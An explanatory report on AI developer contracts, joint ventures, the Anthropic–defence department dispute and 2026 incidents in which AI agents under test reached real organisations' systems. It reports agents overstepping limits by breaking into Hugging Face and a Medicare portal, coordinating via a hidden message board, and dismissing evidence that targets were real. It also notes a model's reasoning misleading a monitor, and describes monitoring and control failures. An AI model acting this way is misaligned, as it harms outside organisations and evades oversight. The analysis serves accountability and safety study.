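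OpenAI's motives were probably mixed. IDC, a market research company, pointed out that removing the models from Cursor would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. Musk was also suing OpenAI's leaders that year. None of this disproves OpenAI's concern about compliance, especially since Musk had made his admission under oath. But a developer can use a safety clause to hurt a competitor, so a partner negotiating one could reasonably ask for a written explanation or a quick independent review.

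OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November, it extended access without setting a new end date, according to the French news report *OpenAI fait volte-face*, from Clubic. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had changed Cursor's name to Grok Build two days earlier. Grok Build would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including OpenAI's most capable models, Astra and Sol 6.2. OpenAI said it had improved its own safeguards and that the agreement contained stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

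Neither company has explained what the protections are. The mention of outputs suggests that OpenAI wanted to stop SpaceX from training its own models on them, which is at least as much a commercial concern as a safety one. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product it had just bought for $60 billion, but Clubic notes that nothing confirms these guesses. The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power. Whether it made anyone safer depends on the new terms, and SpaceX got access to more powerful models than those OpenAI had planned to take away.

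The public evidence about these contracts is biased toward disputes. Outsiders learned about the Cursor contract's ownership clause because OpenAI wanted to cancel, and about the limits of Claude Gov's monitoring because Anthropic sued. Contracts between companies that get along tend to stay private, so the known examples probably make these relationships look more hostile than they usually are.

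### Who decides in a joint venture?

A developer that owns part of its partner has influence as an owner as well as through a contract. In February 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank announced a joint venture to sell OpenAI's technology to large Japanese companies. They said that OpenAI would own half and a company set up by SoftBank would own the other half. The announcement did not describe the safety terms, the board's voting rules or how disagreements would be settled.

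Suppose such a venture has four directors, two from each owner. OpenAI's directors want to withdraw a model that has turned out to be good at finding weaknesses in banking software. SoftBank's directors refuse because several banks have built their customer service on it. The vote is tied, so the board makes no decision and the venture keeps selling the model.

When a joint venture's two owners deadlock, the venture keeps doing what it was already doing. Before a release, this is cautious, because the model stays unreleased until both agree. After a release, it can keep a dangerous model in use. Joint-venture agreements can provide ways to break a deadlock, such as giving the chair an extra vote, referring the dispute to the owners' chief executives, or letting one owner buy the other's shares. But a buyout can take months, and even a meeting between chief executives may take too long if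 criminals are already using the model.

Reserved matters, the decisions that need every owner's consent, can cause the same problem. Owners usually want a veto over large changes to the business, and SoftBank could reasonably argue that withdrawing the main product is one. If the agreement requires SoftBank's consent for such a change, OpenAI needs that consent even to withdraw the product for safety reasons. The owners can avoid this by exempting urgent safety restrictions from the reserved matters.

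A better solution is to put the power to suspend the service in the licence. If the model runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can suspend the service as the supplier without a vote by the venture's directors. SoftBank might still sue for lost profits, so the licence should state that OpenAI may suspend the service for safety reasons. If the venture has its own copy of the weights, its engineers have to turn the model off, so OpenAI needs their cooperation or a court order.

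A half-owned venture is probably not a controlled affiliate, so OpenAI's SSC could influence it only through OpenAI's decisions as its supplier. SoftBank is also a large investor in OpenAI, which might make OpenAI's management reluctant to suspend the service.

A developer could also form a venture with investment firms to install its models in companies those firms own. The investors would be selling the service and, through their companies, buying it. They would want the companies to save money quickly and the venture to grow. If the developer held most of the votes, it could impose its safety rules on the venture, but the companies using the models would still be separate customers with their own managers and computers. The venture's engineers would work inside those companies, though, and might notice a disabled filter long before an auditor did. The venture's owners could therefore require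 the engineers to report safety problems to the developer as well as to the venture.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the defence department

A restriction on use is hardest to maintain when the customer runs the model where the developer cannot monitor it and can punish the developer for refusing. The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was such a customer.

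The two sides got along at first. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

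In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation.

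The district court pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one was based on Claude being a danger to national security and the other on Claude being essential. The department also demanded that Anthropic keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

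### The arguments on each side

Anthropic argued that it knew Claude's weaknesses better than its customers did. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

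The department answered that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Hegseth told Anthropic that suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reproduces part of a CNBC interview, reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are broader than the two prohibitions in the court record. Michael may have been describing the company's general terms, or exaggerating.

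The department's most serious worry was that Claude might cause deaths by refusing an instruction during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He concedes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

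Both sides have a point. The military can't base plans on a tool that might stop working, and unlike Anthropic, it answers to elected leaders. But "lawful" is a weak limit if the law doesn't yet address what the technology can do, and a customer's legal authority to do something doesn't mean the model can do it safely. Whether the model can do it safely is easier to settle, because the two sides could test Claude's reliability together and lift a restriction once Claude passed.

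### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a security system, and she found no reasonable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to understand.

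On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided the government did not have to show bad intent. The majority considered the department's fears reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had allegedly objected to a possible operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

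This evidence has weaknesses. The refusals seem to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Judge Lin's order notes that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic had also worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Amodei had said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. But the majority was deciding whether the department's conclusion was reasonable, and judges often accept conclusions about national security that they would not have reached themselves.

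The appeals court's reasoning is a problem for every developer that supplies the government. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. When a developer can't see or control a running copy, training is the only one of its own safeguards that still works. Under this ruling, that training can also be a reason to exclude the developer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans.

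In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision lets the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch. Meanwhile, the designation remains in force. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from defence work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

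### Did the limits hold?

Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, but it had no direct way to check whether the department obeyed them while using Claude, and nobody else outside the government can tell either. CNBC reported, and Freedom Bunker repeated, that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. That would not necessarily have broken either prohibition, since Anthropic allowed many military uses.

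Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that refusing to change the contract could cost it other contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It could survive this because it had many other customers and, by November, a stock market value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer that depended on one government contract would probably have given in.

The prohibitions also covered only Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and since January he had required every new AI contract to permit any lawful use. If a competitor's model is as unreliable in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic's refusal will have changed whose model the weapon uses without making the weapon safer. Anthropic's position would be much stronger if other developers insisted on the same two limits, but each of them can win the department's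 business by accepting the terms Anthropic refused.

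## What happens when an incident crosses company or national borders?

A developer's contractual right to suspend a model is useful only if the developer learns of a problem in time. In 2026, several developers discovered, sometimes months late, that their models had entered the computer systems of unconnected organisations. Other incidents that year involved a foreign government's health portal and two companies in the same group that put different restrictions on the same model.

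### Tests that reached real companies

Frontier developers hire Irregular, a security company, to measure how well unreleased models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular builds a simulated company network and asks the model to break into it. The developer usually switches off its misuse filters for these tests, so the main protection for everyone else is the barrier between the test network and the internet.

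In some tests that barrier was missing, and models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI reached the internet from Irregular's environments and got into the systems of real organisations. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published by Irregular, reports that the company's engineers made up a company name for one test without realising that it matched a real website. In nearly all the runs the model stayed inside the imitation network, but in a handful it targeted the real company.

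The four developers announced their incidents separately. Irregular later confirmed that all the incidents came from the same problem, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Reuters carried Meta's statement in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026), which described one breach of an outside service.

| Developer | Known incidents in Irregular's tests | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
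|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four, the earliest in January 2026 | Its own review of test records, begun on 23 July | 30 July for the first three |
| Meta | One | Probably from Irregular in late July | 5 August |
| OpenAI | At least one | Probably from Irregular in late July | By 7 August |
| Google | Three company systems, in May 2026 | Probably from Irregular in late July | 18 September |

Irregular had no reported part in two other incidents from the same summer. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own research systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported the other on 4 August. It said that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

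### Who was watching the tests?

Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic wrote the instructions, which told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Irregular's machines did have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and states that neither knew about it until late July. Someone had to compare Anthropic's instructions with Irregular's network settings to spot the mistake, and apparently neither company had given anyone that job.

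Either company could have stopped a run, because Irregular controlled the machines and Anthropic controlled access to Claude. The runs Anthropic eventually identified each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for most evaluations it only ran automated checks afterwards, on a sample of the records.

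Irregular has explained why it missed the breaches. It typically runs thousands of simulations and delivers results within 48 to 72 hours. The breaches happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary security software is little help because it raises an alarm whenever a model attacks something, even when the test calls for an attack.

This is a good explanation of why a person skimming the records would miss a breach, but it is less convincing for network traffic. A sealed test network should send almost nothing to the outside world, so a connection to an unknown website is a warning sign however normal the attack looks. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

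It is still unclear whose job it was to read the network logs. On 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for the second time whether anyone had collected them and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He thought the company's first reply had not addressed the question.

### Anthropic's search through its records

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had done anything similar.

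1. On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began its review, found signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.
2. On 24 July, it identified three incidents, the earliest from April.
3. On 27 July, it told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.
4. On 30 July, it told the public.
5. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January.

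The first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a breach, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it had AI agents search the records, but they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs while collecting material for METR, an evaluator that was going to investigate the incidents. In them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months earlier.

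Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reassuringly, it picked up the January case, which the first review had missed. But Anthropic found that a model can mislead an AI reviewer. One of its new monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation.

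Casar objected that nothing suggested Anthropic would ever have caught these incidents on its own. The dates support him, since the earliest of the first three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months and Anthropic did not begin looking until two days after OpenAI's announcement.

An outside organisation caught part of one incident as it happened. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's automatic security removed the package after about an hour. But the registry had no reason to connect the package with Anthropic, and Anthropic told the registry's staff about the test only after its own review.

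Anthropic disclosed quickly once it knew, and its first account turned out to be incomplete. Disclosing quickly was probably the right choice, because the affected organisations needed to change passwords and check for damage, and they could do that without knowing whether there was a fourth victim.

### How the news reached the other developers

Irregular was the only company that knew which developers had used the faulty environment. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, and Anthropic says it told Irregular on 27 July. These statements can both be true if Anthropic's warning led Irregular to check its other customers' tests. Meta and Google would then have learned of their breaches only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to look.

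Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. Google's incidents became public six weeks after that refusal, 50 days after Anthropic's announcement. If Irregular had told Google in late July, it already knew when it declined to answer that another client was affected.

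Irregular was probably protecting its customers' confidentiality. It timed its report to follow their public statements "out of respect for their respective processes". Irregular also says it made sure the affected parties were notified, so the organisations the models broke into may have heard long before the public did.

The separate announcements were still misleading. Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would raise concerns about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment raises concerns about how developers manage suppliers. For most of the summer, the public had reason to believe that four developers had lost control of their models. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the models or inspect the contractor would have needed to know about the shared cause from the start.

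### Was it the contractor's fault or the model's?

Meta attributed its breach to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular accepted that it had failed to spot the real company's name and left internet access on by mistake. But it told Reuters that the incident was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", meaning that the models did not have to defeat any barrier to get out.

Irregular also says that the problem came from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July account, which describes three incidents, each in a different scenario. Irregular's report concentrates on the scenario with the real company's name, so it may be right about the breaches that several customers had in common, but it doesn't explain the others.

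In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, although it promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". After a longer investigation, it changed its view of the models, concluding that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that its targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing its task. One model stopped when it realised it was attacking a real system. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company must be part of the exercise and carried on.

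Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The exact rates may not carry over to the real world, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation before they did any harm. But the difference between models in the same setting suggests that the environment was not the only cause.

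Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Each explanation calls for a fix that only one company can make. Irregular can isolate its networks, but only the developer can retrain the model. A developer that blames the incidents entirely on its contractor has little reason to retrain it.

### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack

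In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could get the evidence without going through a contractor. It had trained the agents, built their test environment and employed the people monitoring it. Even so, it took about eight weeks from the first warning to understand what was happening.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert, which OpenAI disclosed in its technical report. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs the contacts between the two companies from OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

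| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's on-call staff, who traced the activity to the agents' message board | They decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
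| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident | The security team repaired the service, and testing resumed within days |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise | The tests continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, apparently to ask whether OpenAI was affected |
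| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that the attackers had used them | OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI made its role public | It began a review with outside advisers, overseen by the SSC |

By the end of June, two groups inside OpenAI had seen the agents using an improvised message board. The leaders who responded to the crash in July did not know how important the board was, so they treated the crash as an ordinary security problem. They blocked the route the agents had used, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the message board, but the agents set up a new one by 8 July.

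OpenAI was much better at reporting a software flaw than at reporting strange behaviour by its own agents. By 8 July, four days after the crash, it had told the supplier of the affected software about a weakness the agents had exploited. Security teams have sent suppliers such reports for decades, and everyone involved knows how to handle them. OpenAI apparently had no equally familiar way to report, for example, that its agents were cooperating when they should have been isolated from each other.

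The people on call on 27 June had the best opportunity to prevent the attack, two weeks before it started. Their decision looks bad in hindsight, but they were looking at a cybersecurity test, in which agents are supposed to probe for weaknesses, and they may not have known about the May sightings or the agents' internet access. Someone who had connected the two warnings would have had a much stronger reason to stop the test.

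Not For Private Gain argues that the published details strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The claim that the attack was avoidable is easier to defend than the claim that it was foreseeable, because stopping the tests in June would have prevented it whether or not anyone could have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face.

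### What the victim could and could not do

Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help, using AI software that looks for unusual activity. It reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But it couldn't switch off the agents because they were running at OpenAI, and on 16 July it didn't yet know whose they were.

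Hugging Face's announcement could have ended the confusion that day, because it described an attack by autonomous AI agents, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had recently got around the company's controls. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but apparently as a potential victim. No one began to stop the tests until three days later, after a separate alert inside OpenAI.

OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role ten days after the attack began on 11 July, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI was unaware of that role for nine of those days and disclosed it the day after finding out. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have made almost no difference. Better communication inside OpenAI could have shortened the delay by more than a week and might have prevented the attack.

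Another developer's safeguards also slowed Hugging Face's response. Tom's Hardware reported that Hugging Face staff asked two of Anthropic's models to help analyse the records of the attack. Anthropic's filters blocked both requests, as they would an attacker's, because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. A developer could avoid blocking victims by verifying security teams in advance and giving them a version of its model with fewer restrictions.

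Other organisations besides Hugging Face needed to know about the incident. The agents also got into an application run by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account on another service, which OpenAI did not name. When an attack passes through several companies, each has only part of the evidence. The developer whose agents are responsible has the most complete record, so its failure to share information does the most harm.

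### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, between one and three months later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after the discovery. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

The second delay is harder to excuse. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could not warn anyone because it did not yet understand the incident. But when it told Australia, it had known about the access for at least ten days. By comparison, Anthropic identified the organisations that Claude had broken into and began contacting them three days later.

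A developer may understandably want to wait until it is sure that its agents were responsible, knows exactly what they saw, or has asked lawyers which foreign laws apply. But the operator of a health portal can do things that the developer can't, such as examining its own records, closing the route that the agents used and warning patients if necessary. It can start as soon as it knows the date and the part of the system involved, so a short first warning, with a full report later, would serve it much better than a complete account several weeks later.

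Distance can also make it harder to know whom to tell. A developer's security team in California may have no contact in a foreign health department. Staff at a local subsidiary, if there is one, may know the right official but lack access to headquarters' records. Unless the group has decided beforehand who will report the incident, each office can reasonably assume that the other will do it.

### One model with two sets of restrictions

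In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's model, to edit pictures of others into sexualised images. The incident involved no hidden breach. People could use the model on X, the social network, or in xAI's own app. Both services belonged to the same corporate group but applied different restrictions.

A restriction on one service does not protect the person in the photograph if the other service will still make the same image. Someone refused on X can try again in the app and post the result anywhere. But in this case a single owner controlled both services and could have ordered them to follow the same rule.

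Regulators were in a weaker position than the owner because their powers over the two companies differed. A law written for social networks typically covers what users post and share. An app that makes an image and shows it to one person may fall partly or wholly outside that law, even if the image is identical to one posted on a social network. A regulator could then demand changes on X but might need a different law, or a different authority, to deal with the app.

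Two services can have good reasons to use different settings. A social network can spread an image to millions of people within hours, so it might need extra limits on posting. But the harm from a sexualised image of a real person begins when someone makes it, so the rule on making such images should be the same everywhere the model runs.

### Where the time went

The length of each delay gives a clue to its cause.

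| Incident | From the first breach until the developer recognised it | From recognition until the affected organisation heard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to about three months | Three days, for the two organisations it could reach |
| Hugging Face | Nine days, though the first internal warning was about eight weeks old | About one day |
| Medicare portal | One to three months | 10 to 40 days |

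In Irregular's tests, most of the delay came before anyone knew there was a problem, because neither company was clearly responsible for checking the network. At OpenAI, people knew parts of what had happened but had no reliable way to combine them. Better detection would help most in both cases. In the Medicare case, a firm deadline for notice could have shortened the second delay by weeks. Neither remedy would have helped with Grok, since people already knew about the images and the group only had to apply one rule to both services.

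If a notice deadline starts when a company "discovers" an incident, the company can postpone the deadline by investigating slowly or classing the early signs as minor. OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the agents on 27 June, but the company did not connect its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July. A deadline could have started on either date, depending on its wording. Some laws also set reporting deadlines, which the company must meet regardless of its contracts.

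### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and restarted them under new conditions. It now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to keep the test environment off the internet by default and to check this before every evaluation. The tester should also let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, and confirm that the task is possible, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to search outside the test environment. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

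The wording of the instructions has changed too. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection on by mistake, the second sentence is false and encourages the model to believe that everything it finds is part of the simulation, while the first still clearly prohibits access.

Irregular has promised to document each test's setup with its customers, check invented company names before every run, and create a team to challenge its security assumptions. It also wants the industry to agree in advance on how companies share evidence such as test records. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that Irregular gave no dates for these measures and named nobody responsible for them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. His criticism matters more for a contractor than for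 most companies, because several competing developers rely on Irregular's fixes.

When OpenAI's monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, the people on call now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that nothing was wrong, and they had just traced the activity to real agents. But the rule would have applied only if the software had classed the alert as severe.

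OpenAI has also extended the software that reads its models' written reasoning. Before the attack, it covered many training runs and most internal programming work, but not the tests in which the agents escaped. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this attack. The company is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

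The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

Almost all of these changes help a company notice a problem or stop its own models. The main exception is Irregular's proposal for sharing evidence, which depends on other companies agreeing. None of the published changes gives a developer or contractor a fixed number of hours to warn another company or a foreign government.

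## Is one refusal enough, or should several reviewers have to agree?

OpenAI's on-call staff decided on 27 June that a cybersecurity test could continue, and nobody else had to agree. A second reviewer might have stopped the test two weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. However, anyone who can say no will sometimes stop safe work. How many people or companies should have to approve a model depends on how often they approve unsafe models or reject safe ones, and on how serious each mistake is.

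### Either reviewer, or both?

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; journal version 1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares two kinds of organisation that have to choose among good and bad projects. In a polyarchy, any one unit can approve a project, so a project that one unit rejects gets a second chance at another. In a hierarchy, a lower unit passes the projects it likes to a higher unit, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. If the reviewers are equally skilled in both, the polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and also more of the bad ones.

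Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each reviewer of a new AI model approves it with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe. Suppose also that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, so an error by one doesn't make an error by another more likely. If either of two reviewers may release the model, an unsafe one is blocked only when both reject it. That happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so 36% of unsafe models are released. If both must agree, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) are released.

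| Rule | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
| Either of two may release | 99% | 36% |
| Both of two must agree | 81% | 4% |
| Any of five may release | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| Three of five must agree | 99% | 6% |
| Four of five must agree | 92% | 0.7% |
| All five must agree | 59% | 0.03% |

The DSB apparently required both parties to agree. With five reviewers, requiring unanimous approval stops nearly every unsafe model but also blocks 41% of the safe ones.

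Real reviewers can ask for a stronger filter or a smaller release instead of simply approving or refusing, so a refusal does less harm than the table implies.

### When is a second approval worth its cost?

Let q be the chance that a model is unsafe, L the loss from releasing an unsafe model and G the gain from releasing a safe one. With one reviewer, the expected result is 0.9(1 − q)G − 0.2qL. With two who must agree, it is 0.81(1 − q)G − 0.04qL. The second reviewer therefore adds

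0.16qL − 0.09(1 − q)G.

This is positive when qL exceeds about 0.56(1 − q)G. If one model in ten is unsafe, a second approval is worth requiring when the loss from an unsafe release is more than about five times the gain from a safe one. The review also costs money, so the loss has to be somewhat larger than that.

Sah and Stiglitz explain the result by looking at cases where the reviewers disagree. Two reviewers split on 18% of safe models and 32% of unsafe ones. Requiring both to approve blocks all of these models, while requiring only one to approve releases them all. The rules therefore differ only in how they treat a split vote, and the threshold is again 0.56.

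Each further approval is harder to justify. A third is justified only if qL exceeds about 2.5(1 − q)G. The multiplier rises to 11 for a fourth and 51 for a fifth, because the earlier reviewers have already caught most of the unsafe models, while each new reviewer still rejects a tenth of the safe ones that reach them.

A committee can avoid much of this loss by tolerating some disagreement. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, found that a committee of a given size should require more approvals when the proposals are worse, and that the committee should be smaller when reviews cost more. In the example here, requiring four approvals out of five approves more safe models and fewer unsafe ones than requiring two out of two, though it takes five reviews instead of two.

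Requiring all five reviewers to approve a release is better than requiring four only when qL exceeds about 51(1 − q)G. If one model in ten is unsafe and a safe release is worth $1 billion, the loss from an unsafe release would have to exceed roughly $460 billion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, so unanimity could be worth requiring for the most dangerous models, but not for ordinary releases.

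The timing of the reviews also matters. If all five reviewers must agree and each looks at a model only after the previous one has approved it, an unsafe model gets 1.2 reviews on average and a safe one 4.1. If all five review at the same time, every model gets five. But Sah and Stiglitz point out that reviewing in sequence takes the longest, and a project can lose value while it waits.

Delay can make a second review harder to justify. If the review takes long enough to destroy 10% of the value of a safe release, the threshold for the second approval rises from 0.56 to about 1.07, so the potential loss has to be nearly twice as large. Delay can also do harm directly if the new version fixes a weakness in the old one.

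### When the second reviewer adds nothing

All these figures hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the pair approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, just as one reviewer would. If the second copies the first in half of cases, the pair approves 12% of unsafe models instead of 4%.

A shared blind spot is worse, because the extra reviewers still block safe models. Suppose each of the five reviewers still approves 20% of unsafe models overall, but they all rely on the same test, and 10% of unsafe models pass it because it doesn't cover the relevant danger. Requiring unanimity then lets through 10% of unsafe models, more than 300 times the 0.03% in the table, while the share of safe models released could still be only 59%.

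Frontier developers and their partners could easily end up in this position. A developer's advisory panel, its directors and its cloud host might all read the same staff report. Giving the host a vote would then add much less protection than having it run different tests. Even a separate check can fail in the same way if it depends on the same evidence, as Anthropic found when a model's written reasoning misled one of its monitoring tools.

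Reviewers may also relax when they know that somebody else will check. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers in a hierarchy rationally set a lower bar than reviewers in a polyarchy, because the next reviewer may still reject a project they wrongly approve. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, describes a less deliberate version, in which people make less effort because they expect others to do the work. Adding backup can then make a system less reliable. If each of two reviewers relaxed enough to approve 45% of unsafe models, the pair would let through about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer.

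These adjustments can even reverse the ranking of the two organisations. Sah and Stiglitz analysed a case in which good and bad projects have equal stakes and reviewers choose their own standards. The polyarchy did better when most projects were bad, because its reviewers became stricter and a wrongly rejected project still got a second review. That case may not carry over to AI models, since one catastrophic release can do far more harm than a safe release does good. But it shows that a developer can't choose the best rule from a table like the one above without knowing how its reviewers will respond.

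### The unilateralist's curse

An approval rule also has to deal with companies that can act without approval. Suppose five companies hold copies of a model's weights and each can release the model alone. Even if all five want what is best for the public, the one most optimistic about release decides whether it happens. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

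*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) models each agent as estimating an action's value with a random error and acting if the estimate is positive. If each agent has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful action, the probability that at least one of N agents approves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2 and five agents, this gives the 67% in the table. In one of the paper's examples, a single agent would make the mistake about 16% of the time, and a group of four would make it about half the time.

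Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. Commercial pressure would make the problem worse, because a company that earns money from a release has a reason to believe it is safe. The same problem arises between developers. Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions on military use, but the defence department could go to a supplier with a more permissive view.

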